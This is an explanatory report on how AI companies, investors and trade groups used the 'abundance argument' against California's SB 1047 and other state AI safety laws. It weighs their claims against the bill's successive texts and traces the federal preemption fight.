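# The abundance argument in AI industry campaigns against state AI safety laws

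## What is the abundance argument, and which laws was it used against?

The abundance argument against regulating artificial intelligence is that regulation would deprive the public of AI's benefits. AI companies, their investors and their trade groups have used it in the United States since 2024, mostly against state laws. It has three steps. The benefit claim is that AI will bring large gains in wealth, health or knowledge. The obstruction claim is that a particular law would reduce or delay those gains. The weighing claim is that the lost gains outweigh the harm the law would prevent. The argument fails if any of these is false. Someone can expect AI to cure diseases and still doubt that a reporting requirement would delay the cures, or accept some delay to avoid a catastrophe.

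The first big target was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The wider dispute included a 2024 Colorado law on AI used for decisions in areas such as jobs and housing, and two 2025 laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) ranked those two as the country's most stringent safety restrictions on AI developers. From 2025, the industry and its allies in Washington campaigned against state AI laws as a whole, at first through a proposed ten-year moratorium.

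The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made all three steps of the argument in one paragraph of a letter to SB 1047's author, State Senator Scott Wiener (a16z, 2024). The firm wrote that AI offers "profound opportunities to provide broad social benefits" and that a law aimed at the technology itself, rather than at bad conduct, would "undermine development of this promising technology". It also argued that the bill's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, because existing statutes already prohibit the harms in question, such as bioweapons and large cyberattacks.

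The firm did not quantify either side of that comparison. Its conclusion relied on treating the safety gain as close to zero, and elsewhere in the letter it called the benefits to California "essentially nil". The comparison therefore depends on whether laws that punish attackers afterwards prevent as much harm as laws that make developers take precautions beforehand, and Wiener's bill assumed that they do not.

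Many of the industry's texts do not weigh AI's benefits against its risks. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* warned that the bill could slow a field with "immense promise" for science, medicine and economic growth. In a letter to Newsom, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) cited a McKinsey estimate that generative AI would add $2.6 to $4.4 trillion a year, but did not say how much of that SB 1047 would put at risk.

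### Four neighboring arguments

The same letters usually contain other objections that are easy to mistake for the abundance argument. In its letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) cited competition with China, a patchwork of state laws, engineers leaving California and slower innovation.

The argument about China concerns the United States' lead in AI. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that the campaign website a16z set up warned that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development". A rule that slowed every country equally would not reduce the United States' lead, though it would delay the benefits of AI for everyone. A cure would still work if a Chinese laboratory found it first.

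The patchwork argument is an objection to the number and variety of laws. Companies say that differing state rules make it too costly to offer one product nationwide. A single federal statute would resolve this complaint however strict it was, but it might not resolve the abundance argument, because a strict federal statute could delay AI's benefits just as a state one might. Campaigners often combine the two objections. The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026) describes the industry's position as the claim that 50 regimes would slow development and give China an advantage.

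Opponents also warned that companies would leave the state. In its letter to Wiener, a16z pointed to Apple, HP and Tesla, which had moved headquarters or built large sites elsewhere, and the signatories of the R Street Institute letter worried about California's tax revenue. Such departures would hurt California, but the public at large would lose much less, since a company that moves to Texas can carry on with the same research. The warning also conflicts with the claim that the bill would hold back AI. To the extent that developers could avoid the bill's burdens by moving out of state, as a16z maintained, the bill could not have held back AI very much.

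The last of the four is about startups. In a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, Midha called the bill a "regressive tax on AI innovation", arguing that large companies have lawyers and lobbyists to deal with it and small ones do not. Legislators can answer this with an exemption. Wiener thought he had done so by limiting the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but a16z replied that startups often spend that much and that the bill also applied to people who modified a covered model. The complaint is about who gets to build AI, so it supports the abundance argument only if startups would deliver benefits that larger companies would not.

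The abundance argument is different from the "abundance" movement in US housing and energy policy, whose supporters want to make it easier to build homes and power lines.

### Where the industry's version came from

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of a16z, published the best-known statement of the idea, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, on October 16, 2023. Andreessen (2023) argued that medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what people and AI could achieve together, and that AI can fix common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He concluded that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that it is a form of murder when people die because an AI that could have saved them was "prevented from existing".

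The manifesto also has a section headed "Abundance", in which Andreessen measured abundance by falling prices, because a lower price leaves buyers with more to spend, just as a raise would. He argued that if intelligence and energy become cheap enough, all physical goods will end up costing about as little as pencils. Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he wrote that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it creates, and that the rest goes to society.

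This argument is incomplete as an argument about a particular law. Andreessen named no bill and did not ask how much any given rule would slow anything down, which a finding about who gains from technology in general cannot show. He also did not weigh the harm that a safety law might prevent. He listed "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the names of a "demoralization campaign", and he counted the Precautionary Principle as an enemy. That principle is roughly the rule that a technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe, and he blamed it for holding back nuclear power. The R Street Institute letter later made the same principle its first objection to SB 1047.

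Andreessen was already in touch with lawmakers. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to him, and that he was due at Schumer's next AI forum a week later. In December 2023, Horowitz announced that the firm would donate to "techno-optimist" candidates. Karpf's *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024) reported that by the following July the firm had put nearly $50 million into political committees, most of it into Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry committee.

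Karpf was responding to *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), which the two founders published on July 5. "Little Tech" is their term for startups, as opposed to the largest technology companies. They promised to support politicians who favored Little Tech and oppose those who did not, regardless of party or any other issue. Most of the document is the startup argument, that big companies use regulation to shut out new ones. The founders end by arguing that having fewer startups slows productivity growth, and therefore economic growth, so ordinary people see little improvement in their living standards. Their complaints were all about the federal government, and they mentioned no state law. Four weeks later, their firm sent Wiener its letter on SB 1047.

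### State bills and federal preemption

A legislator introduces a state bill, committees in both chambers examine and often amend it, and both chambers must pass the same text before the governor signs or vetoes it. California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it has not done so for decades, so the governor's veto is in practice final.

Opponents of SB 1047 wrote to decision-makers at nearly every stage of this process. Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047* (2024) described a burst of op-eds, open letters and white papers in early August. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on August 6. Members of Congress wrote to Newsom on August 15, while the bill was still in committee. On August 19 they wrote to the Assembly's speaker, acknowledging improvements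 but saying that substantial problems remained. On August 22, before the Assembly had voted, the Chamber asked Newsom to veto the bill.

Congress can also override a state law through preemption. This power rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, distinguishes two forms. In express preemption, a federal statute states which state laws it overrides. In implied preemption, courts infer that federal law overrides a state law because federal rules leave no room for state ones, because nobody could obey both, or because the state law obstructs a federal purpose. Congress can also choose floor preemption, which sets a national minimum and allows stricter state laws.

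A moratorium bars states from acting for a fixed period and need not replace their laws with anything. Removing state laws without a federal replacement would be unusual. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviewed a century of new technologies and found that Congress typically supplied a federal rule when it removed state ones.

Industry prefers a single federal rule partly because of cost. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so each additional set of requirements adds expense without opening a new market. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, accepted that preemption would in principle give developers consistent rules and simpler compliance. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe a similar case from the 1960s, when car makers resisted California's emissions limits and called for national standards only once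 New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own.

The federal rule may also be weaker than the state law it replaces. Congress replaced Vermont's labeling requirement for genetically modified food with a much milder one within weeks of its taking effect. In *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State AI Regulation* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray found no significant federal legislation on AI, while 38 states had adopted AI laws in 2025 alone. Barring states from regulating AI under those conditions would leave many matters with no specific rule.

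The patchwork and abundance arguments lead to different demands. Someone who objects only to a patchwork of state laws should accept a strict national standard if it is the only one, while someone who worries that regulation will limit AI's benefits should want a light standard or none. Neither would be satisfied with the proposal from the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, for a strong federal minimum standard that states could exceed.

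### Timeline

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, has traced the federal attempts to override state laws up to June 2026. Together with the state laws and the elections, the main events are these:

- February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- May 2024: Colorado enacts its AI Act.
- August 2024: The California legislature passes SB 1047.
- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
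- March 2025: AI companies send the White House their proposals for an AI Action Plan.
- May 2025: The US House passes a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99–1 to strip out the moratorium.
- July 23, 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- August 2025: Technology investors and executives launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections).
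- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- November 2025: President Trump calls for one federal AI standard.
- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- December 2025: Congress passes the annual defense bill without a moratorium, as the Institute for Law & AI had expected.
- December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act.
- January 9, 2026: The Justice Department sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
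- March 20, 2026: The White House asks Congress to preempt "undue" state AI laws.
- June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward a draft preemption bill.
- November 3, 2026: Voters go to the polls in the midterm elections.

### Four tests of influence

It is easy to show that the industry made the abundance argument, but much harder to show that it changed anything, because legislators hear several arguments at once and rarely explain their votes in full.

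A governor who cites delayed cures when vetoing a bill has at least taken up the abundance argument, while one who cites only jobs leaving the state has not. But it is not always clear whether lawmakers took an argument from industry or industry took it from them. On August 7, 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren told Wiener, in a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, that SB 1047 could affect California's innovation economy "without any clear benefit for the public". Here a lawmaker was weighing the bill's costs against its benefits, and two weeks later OpenAI quoted other lines of her letter in its own. Lofgren may have heard the point from industry first. Her letter and one a16z had sent five days earlier cite the same news article about Meta withholding a model from Europe, though anyone following the subject could have found it. Shared wording is stronger evidence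 of borrowing. The NVCA and R Street Institute letters have an almost identical sentence about stifled innovation and harm to California's economy, so they probably should not count as independent opinions.

A change of position after hearing the argument is better evidence of its influence than its use by a long-standing opponent of a bill, who may simply pick up whatever reasons are at hand. The content of the change matters as well as its timing. The Assembly committee amended SB 1047 substantially after the August letters, but an amendment that softens a penalty addresses a complaint about liability and is little evidence that anyone feared for medical progress.

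Other causes may explain the result just as well. A bill can fail because of poor drafting, party loyalty or a rival argument such as competition with China. The influence of money is the hardest to separate from that of the abundance argument, because a16z offered politicians its reasoning and financial support together. A legislator who sided with the firm may have found the argument convincing or may have wanted to avoid a well-funded opponent.

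Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The industry's expectations of AI had not fallen in the meantime, and the abundance argument was present both times, so it cannot explain the different outcomes by itself. But it could still have influenced the second outcome if fear of losing AI's benefits led legislators to write a milder bill before the text reached the governor.

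## What did opponents of SB 1047 say would be lost?

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered an AI model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that this was about ten times the computing power used to train any model that existed at the time. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the finished model further on new data, would also have come under the bill if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

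The bill was aimed at "critical harms", which were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage; and disasters of similar size, including any a model caused while acting largely on its own.

Under SB 1047, before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, including how it would test for critical harms, and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to run the tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. From 2026, it also had to hire an independent auditor every year. It had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within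 72 hours.

The bill let employees and contractors report dangers to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, and prohibited developers from stopping them or retaliating. The attorney general could sue developers that broke the rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

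SB 1047 would not have required a license to train or release a model. It also called for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and startups cheaper access to AI hardware.

The legislature's findings at the start of SB 1047 listed advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science among the benefits AI could bring to Californians. Both sides therefore broadly agreed that AI could bring benefits, and opponents had to show that the bill would obstruct them.

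### Losses the opponents named

Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade group, came closest to making the full abundance argument, months before the main campaign. In March, it wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee that generative AI could let students converse with historical figures in their own languages, bring medical advances against conditions such as Alzheimer's, and remove barriers for filmmakers. Its next sentence was "Unfortunately, this bill threatens those advances."

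The early bill exempted models derived from existing ones from most of its duties, so Chamber of Progress expected fewer new models, weaker competition and less choice for developers who build applications on them. This is a coherent account of how a safety law could slow AI's spread, but it is less convincing as an explanation of how one could delay a treatment for Alzheimer's, since a medical laboratory can use an established company's model as easily as a newcomer's. The group praised CalCompute but judged that the bill's problems outweighed it.

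The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited McKinsey's estimate of what generative AI would add to the economy. It also reported that nearly a third of California's small businesses already used AI to increase their profits, and that 60% of small businesses believed AI would help them. It feared that the bill would deter them from using open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. But no existing model met the bill's threshold, so the businesses that already used AI were using models the bill didn't cover. The figures are evidence that AI was useful, but they are little evidence of what its users would have lost under SB 1047.

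The coalition letter that the R Street Institute published has just one sentence on science, medicine and growth. The signatories were more specific in warning about safety research. They argued that open-source models had been essential for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and that the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier. If they were right, the public would have lost some of the knowledge needed to make AI safe, which should have concerned the bill's supporters too.

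Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models, made a similar point in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024). Jernite said that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train large models, and that these are indispensable to the scientific understanding of the technology. Jernite nonetheless agreed with the bill's aim of making developers more accountable.

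The NVCA spent about a third of its August 6 letter on jobs and tax revenue. It counted more than 4,200 California AI startups that had raised $159 billion since 2020, and predicted further gains for universities, commercial landlords and the state budget. It mentioned medicine, climate change and science in a single clause at the end. Most of these benefits were local and would have moved with the industry if it left California. The association also claimed that the bill could leave Californians more vulnerable by stopping local companies from building AI to protect against dangerous models from elsewhere. It wrote again on September 12, this time asking Newsom to veto the bill.

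a16z mentioned "broad social benefits" once in 14 pages. It referred elsewhere to AI's importance for economic growth and to the advantages of open-source models, but most of the letter consists of legal objections. The firm argued that the bill's definitions were too vague, that its penalties went beyond existing liability law, and that it violated the Constitution by burdening interstate commerce.

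OpenAI's letter is another weak example of the abundance argument. OpenAI wrote that AI "holds great promise" and compared it to the telephone and the internet, but used the comparison to argue that the federal government should regulate AI, as it does those technologies. OpenAI's main reason was national security. It wrote that federal agencies have the expertise on biological and nuclear weapons, and that states competing with them for scarce specialists would weaken the country's defenses. It was content for states to legislate on deepfakes and hiring bias.

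Wiener replied the same day that he too would prefer Congress to act but doubted it would. He added that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill. That was largely true of OpenAI's letter, which mentioned the safety protocols and the attorney general's role only to argue that they belonged at the federal level.

Other opponents focused on California and on open-source software. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* quoted Google's warning that the state would become one of the "least favorable jurisdictions" in the world for AI, and startup founders' claim that vague language could "kill California tech". The founders made that claim in a letter organized by Y Combinator, a startup incubator. According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, the signatories came from more than 140 companies, some of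 them in healthcare.

Meta objected that the bill would make AI less safe, endanger open-source models, rely on standards that did not exist and fragment regulation (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and prominent AI researcher, wrote in *Fortune* that the shutdown requirement would "devastate the open-source community". Lovely noted in *Lies and deception* that a16z had invested in Li's AI company and that the article did not disclose this.

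The table shows which arguments each opponent made. For Y Combinator's founders, Meta, Google and Li, it covers the passages that journalists and other writers quoted.

| Opponent (2024) | Public benefits of AI | US lead or China | Federal rule or patchwork | Harm to California | Startups or open source | How much of the text states public benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress, March 11 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | About a sixth |
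| Y Combinator's founders, June | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | None quoted |
| Meta, June | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | None quoted |
| R Street Institute coalition, by June 23 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One sentence, plus a point about safety research |
| Google | No | No | No | Yes | No | None quoted |
| a16z, August 2 | Yes | Yes | Interstate commerce only | Yes | Yes | A few phrases in 14 pages |
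| NVCA, August 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One clause, plus about a third on jobs and taxes |
| Fei-Fei Li, August | No | No | No | No | Yes | None quoted |
| OpenAI, August 21 | In passing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A few phrases |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, August 22 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Under a fifth |

Trade groups wrote more about public benefits than OpenAI or a16z did. This may be because trade groups also represent businesses that use AI, while developers and their investors were more worried about liability. But even the trade groups wrote mostly about other matters. Harm to California and harm to startups or open-source software were much more common themes than delayed cures.

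Chamber of Progress, the R Street coalition, a16z, the NVCA, OpenAI and the U.S. Chamber did not estimate how long the bill would delay any benefit or what it would cost a developer to comply. None of them mentioned the whistleblower protections, which would be hard to present as a threat to medical progress. The Markup noticed that Meta, Microsoft and Google had also said little about those protections in their long letters.

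Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, rejected the claim that the bill would obstruct AI development. He argued that requiring large AI companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities should not slow them down much, because they had already publicly promised to do so. He also suggested that the bill would protect AI's benefits, because a disaster could destroy public trust and the industry's freedom to experiment.

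The opponents' best answer was that a legal duty has consequences that a voluntary promise does not. a16z argued that executives would hesitate to develop models if they had to certify to the government uncertain predictions about risk. It also pointed out that a startup could suddenly lose a model it relied on if the attorney general had it shut down. Of all the arguments in the letters, this one explains most concretely how the bill could lead to the loss of a service. But under the bill as it stood at the time, the attorney general could obtain a shutdown only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so the public would have lost the service in the cases where continuing to offer it was most dangerous.

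### Would the bill have covered startups?

Wiener wrote in his July 1 letter that the bill applied to "only large labs, not startups", because of its $100 million threshold. a16z disputed this in its August 2 reply on several grounds, some much better than others.

The firm said startups often spent more than $100 million on training, citing several that had raised more than that from investors. But the bill's $100 million threshold counted only the cost of the computing power for one model, and startups also have to pay for staff, failed experiments and running their products. A startup could raise several times the threshold without training a covered model.

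a16z was on firmer ground about fine-tuning. As the law firm Orrick (2024) summarized the bill in July, a company that fine-tuned a covered model came under the law if it used 3 × 10^25 operations, and there was no minimum cost. Wiener's letter mentioned this rule in one place and then wrote elsewhere that only models costing over $100 million were covered, which was not quite true. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, fine-tuning on that scale would have cost about $30 million. Few startups could have afforded it in 2024, but the price of computing power was falling.

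The firm then overstated the point by claiming that at least three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. Their developers had trained these models from scratch, but the threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. No covered model existed in August 2024, so nobody could have met that part of the definition.

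a16z also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way". It pointed to the term "covered model derivative", which included copies with only small changes and had no minimum for computing power or cost. But the duties fell on the "developer", which both the committee's June text and the final bill defined as someone who had trained or fine-tuned a model above the thresholds. The bill included derivatives to keep the original developer responsible for lightly modified copies. A startup that adapted a covered model to read medical scans, for example, would have had no duties of its own unless it passed the fine-tuning threshold.

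The bill also let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, change the computing thresholds from 2027, and a16z saw a significant risk that this would bring more and more startups under the bill. The firm wrote that the bill placed no requirements on this process, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had required any change to reflect scientific literature and accepted standards, and to target the models with the greatest risk. The Division could not change the $100 million figure, but a16z's concern was valid for the fine-tuning threshold, which the Division could have lowered and which had no cost limit to protect small companies. The amendments of late August closed this gap with the $10 million minimum, which, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, no agency could change.

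The R Street coalition had the opposite worry about falling prices. It complained that one company might train a model for more than $100 million and face permanent regulation, while a competitor trained an equivalent model for less six months later and avoided regulation. This is the better reading of the bill for newly trained models, because a fixed price limit exempts more of them as computing becomes cheaper. Startups usually follow the largest companies, so they would have been among the first to benefit.

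The stronger argument that the bill would hurt startups concerned open-source models, which many startups build on because they are cheap. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing these models if they were held responsible for what other people did with them. The committee's analysis partly supports this. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power used to train it. But fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) can change a model's behavior, and leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after so much modification by others.

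A cautious company might well have kept its largest models private as a result. Startups' losses would have depended on how many of them needed an open model that large, which the opponents did not say. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, but by late 2026 the best openly downloadable models were Chinese.

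Y Combinator's head of public policy, Luther Lowe, presented the founders' letter as the voice of "Little Tech", according to Gamestartup's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). But Transformer found that no Big Tech company publicly supported the bill, and that all the major AI developers were either lobbying against it or belonged to groups that were. It added that Y Combinator and a16z both owned stakes in OpenAI. If the bill had mainly protected large companies from small competitors, at least some of the large ones would have had a reason to welcome it.

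### Did the campaign misdescribe the bill?

Lovely accused a16z of running a campaign on "misleading claims and outright lies", and Wiener called several statements by a16z and Y Combinator false. Checking these charges requires some care with dates, because the legislature changed the relevant passages several times in 2024:

- Until June, a developer could escape most of the duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability.
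- On June 5, the standard became "reasonable assurance", and the $100 million minimum entered the bill.
- On June 20, after the privacy committee's hearing, this exemption disappeared, and the bill gained the fine-tuning threshold and mandatory audits.
- In late August, the standard became "reasonable care", and the bill no longer required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

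In the most alarming claim, Y Combinator's founders wrote in June that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was false. The California Legislature's June 5 text of the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so a mistaken forecast would not qualify. The text also excused developers who wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith, provided they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they complied.

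a16z's version was that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability". That was accurate as far as it went, though Wiener objected that the firm had not explained that only people who lied to the government risked prosecution. In its August letter, a16z argued that the line was less clear than he suggested, because executives would have to swear to judgments about which risks were worth mentioning. That might have made them nervous, and their lawyers verbose, but an honest omission would still not have been perjury.

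Opponents also exaggerated how much certainty the bill demanded. Lovely quotes a16z's claim that developers had to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for the hazards the bill listed, and the R Street coalition wrote that they would have to "guarantee" it. From June 5 the bill stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The coalition's letter describes the $100 million minimum, which the legislature added on the same day as that definition, so the coalition cannot have been working from an older version. Its criticism of the exemption soon became outdated, though. The exemption had been gone for three days when Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) reposted the letter on June 23.

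The NVCA's letter was much more out of date. On August 6 it quoted the "reasonably exclude the possibility" wording as if it were current, two months after the legislature had replaced it. It also placed the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, although the committee had changed that in June. Its claim that developers had to prevent "any kind of foreseeable harm" was wrong for every version of the bill, all of which covered only disasters.

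Lovely erred in the other direction, writing that the bill had "only ever" asked for reasonable assurance. The wording before June was stricter, and a developer could fairly have worried that it required ruling out a danger almost completely.

The argument about the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", is harder to settle. Y Combinator's founders wrote that it could amount to a ban on open-source AI, and Li made a similar claim in August. Wiener replied that the requirement had never applied to copies outside the developer's control and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear". The June 5 version exempted models under open licenses, as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explained at the time. But the committee later simplified the definition, and the new text required the capability to shut down "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives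 controlled by a developer". a16z noticed that the words about control now applied only to the derivatives.

That reading of the sentence was correct, but it made little difference in practice because the bill counted even an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative. A downloaded copy was a derivative outside the developer's control, so the developer did not need to be able to shut it down. In August, the legislature removed the ambiguity by adding "controlled by a developer" to the first phrase as well. Li's prediction that the provision would devastate open-source AI had no good basis in the text, but the separate worry about responsibility for modified copies did have one.

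a16z also argued that every developer would have to build a kill switch, since nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered. This is unconvincing. The definition depended on computing power and on its cost at the start of training, and a company about to spend $100 million on computing power will have budgeted for it.

Some opponents claimed that the bill would stop the development of frontier models altogether. Chamber of Progress said so in March, and the California Chamber of Commerce later described a catch-22, in which a developer had to show that a model was harmless before training it but could not test the model until it existed. This problem affected only an optional exemption from the bill's safety rules. A developer that could not qualify could still train its model if it followed those rules, so the drafting mistake, though serious, did not support the opponents'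 claim. The committee agreed that the exemption made no sense and removed it.

Meta's complaint about missing standards was fairer. The June 5 text required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included guidance from a Frontier Model Division that did not yet exist. The final bill required them only to consider such guidance. By contrast, Y Combinator's suggestion that courts might apply the bill to Google's search algorithm or to "pedestrian software" ignored the thresholds. The bill defined artificial intelligence broadly, but its duties began only at 10^26 operations and $100 million.

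The founders also wrote that companies outside California would be free of the bill's burdens, which would give others a reason to leave. Wiener answered that, like California's data privacy law, the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was headquartered. a16z replied that the bill contained no such provision. The final version defined "developer" and "person" without reference to any connection to California, so a court would have had to decide how far the law reached.

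Wiener was not always accurate either. He told the two firms that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. According to the committee's June summary, the attorney general could also act on an imminent risk to public safety, before any catastrophe. The bill was therefore more useful as a safety measure, and somewhat more burdensome, than he had described.

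By late August, politicians and companies were citing one another's objections. Lovely reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, cited Li's article when she came out against the bill, and that OpenAI then cited Pelosi.

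## Why was SB 1047 vetoed when later safety laws were signed?

Wiener amended SB 1047 several times before making his largest concessions on August 15, 2024, the day the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, listed the changes in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener dropped the perjury penalty, adopted the "reasonable care" standard, and limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under the earlier version, the attorney general could have sought a fine from a developer that broke the rules even if nothing had gone wrong.

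He also dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, giving its main duties to the state's Government Operations Agency, and removed a rule on uniform pricing that startups and larger companies had both criticized. Under a new causation rule, the developer of an open-source model would not be responsible if someone downloaded the model and turned it into a weapon but could have built an equally dangerous weapon without it.

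A few of the changes made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions, and the attorney general could seek penalties against auditors who knowingly misrepresented what they found.

Most of the amendments addressed complaints about liability, bureaucracy, startups and open-source software. In KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* (2024), Wiener said he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom while California had a huge budget deficit. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill but made the Assembly more likely to pass it.

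### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had proposed many of these changes. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, that it did not support the bill but would if the legislature made a long list of amendments.

Anthropic's main objection to SB 1047 was that nobody yet knew how best to prevent an AI catastrophe. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and applying it to a first product launch exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that state officials who prescribed safety measures in detail would probably get some wrong, and companies would then spend effort on rules that did not make anyone safer. This is a version of the obstruction claim, but the progress Anthropic expected the bill to obstruct was in safety research.

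Anthropic proposed that each large developer write and publish its own safety plan, and that the state punish developers that lied about following theirs. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe caused partly by a plan that fell short of good practice. This lets companies experiment, but it only weakly deters the largest disasters. A company can lose no more than it owns, so a disaster ten times its value costs it about the same as one that just bankrupts it.

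The August amendments adopted Anthropic's requests on the Frontier Model Division, perjury, uniform pricing and the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, and most of what it wanted on fines. Wiener kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. He also kept a duty on cloud companies to identify large customers.

On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original version and Anthropic's own proposal, and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. It said the bill would require companies to be honest about their safety practices, give them a reason to make those practices effective, and lead them to invest more in the science of reducing risk. Anthropic's remaining concerns included unclear rules for audits and the attorney general's power to seek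 court orders before any harm had occurred.

This letter compared the bill's benefits and drawbacks much more carefully than any opponent's letter did. Anthropic accepted that AI held "great promise for California's economy". It also thought that AI might make serious misuse possible within one to three years, that the amendments had greatly reduced the danger to innovation, and that companies like itself could manage the cost of complying. It therefore agreed with the benefit claim, mostly rejected the obstruction claim, and tentatively rejected the weighing claim.

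Anthropic was not a neutral judge, since it already had the kind of safety policy the bill required and might have gained from a law that bound its competitors. But it pointed out that Google and OpenAI, which both opposed the bill, had similar policies, so their costs should have been manageable too.

### Democrats in Congress

Of the bill's opponents, fellow Democrats probably mattered most to the governor. Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley, was the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In her August 7 letter to Wiener, she contrasted "demonstrable" risks, such as discrimination and deepfakes, with the "hypothetical" disasters that SB 1047 addressed. She argued that the bill depended on safety tests and standards that did not exist yet, and asked the legislature to put it aside for further study.

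Lofgren also predicted that kill switches would ruin businesses based on AI models, because no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off. That seems wrong, since many companies were already building products on models that OpenAI and others ran on their own servers and could withdraw. She made a better point about open-source models, citing a federal report from July that advised the government to monitor them for new dangers but not to restrict them yet.

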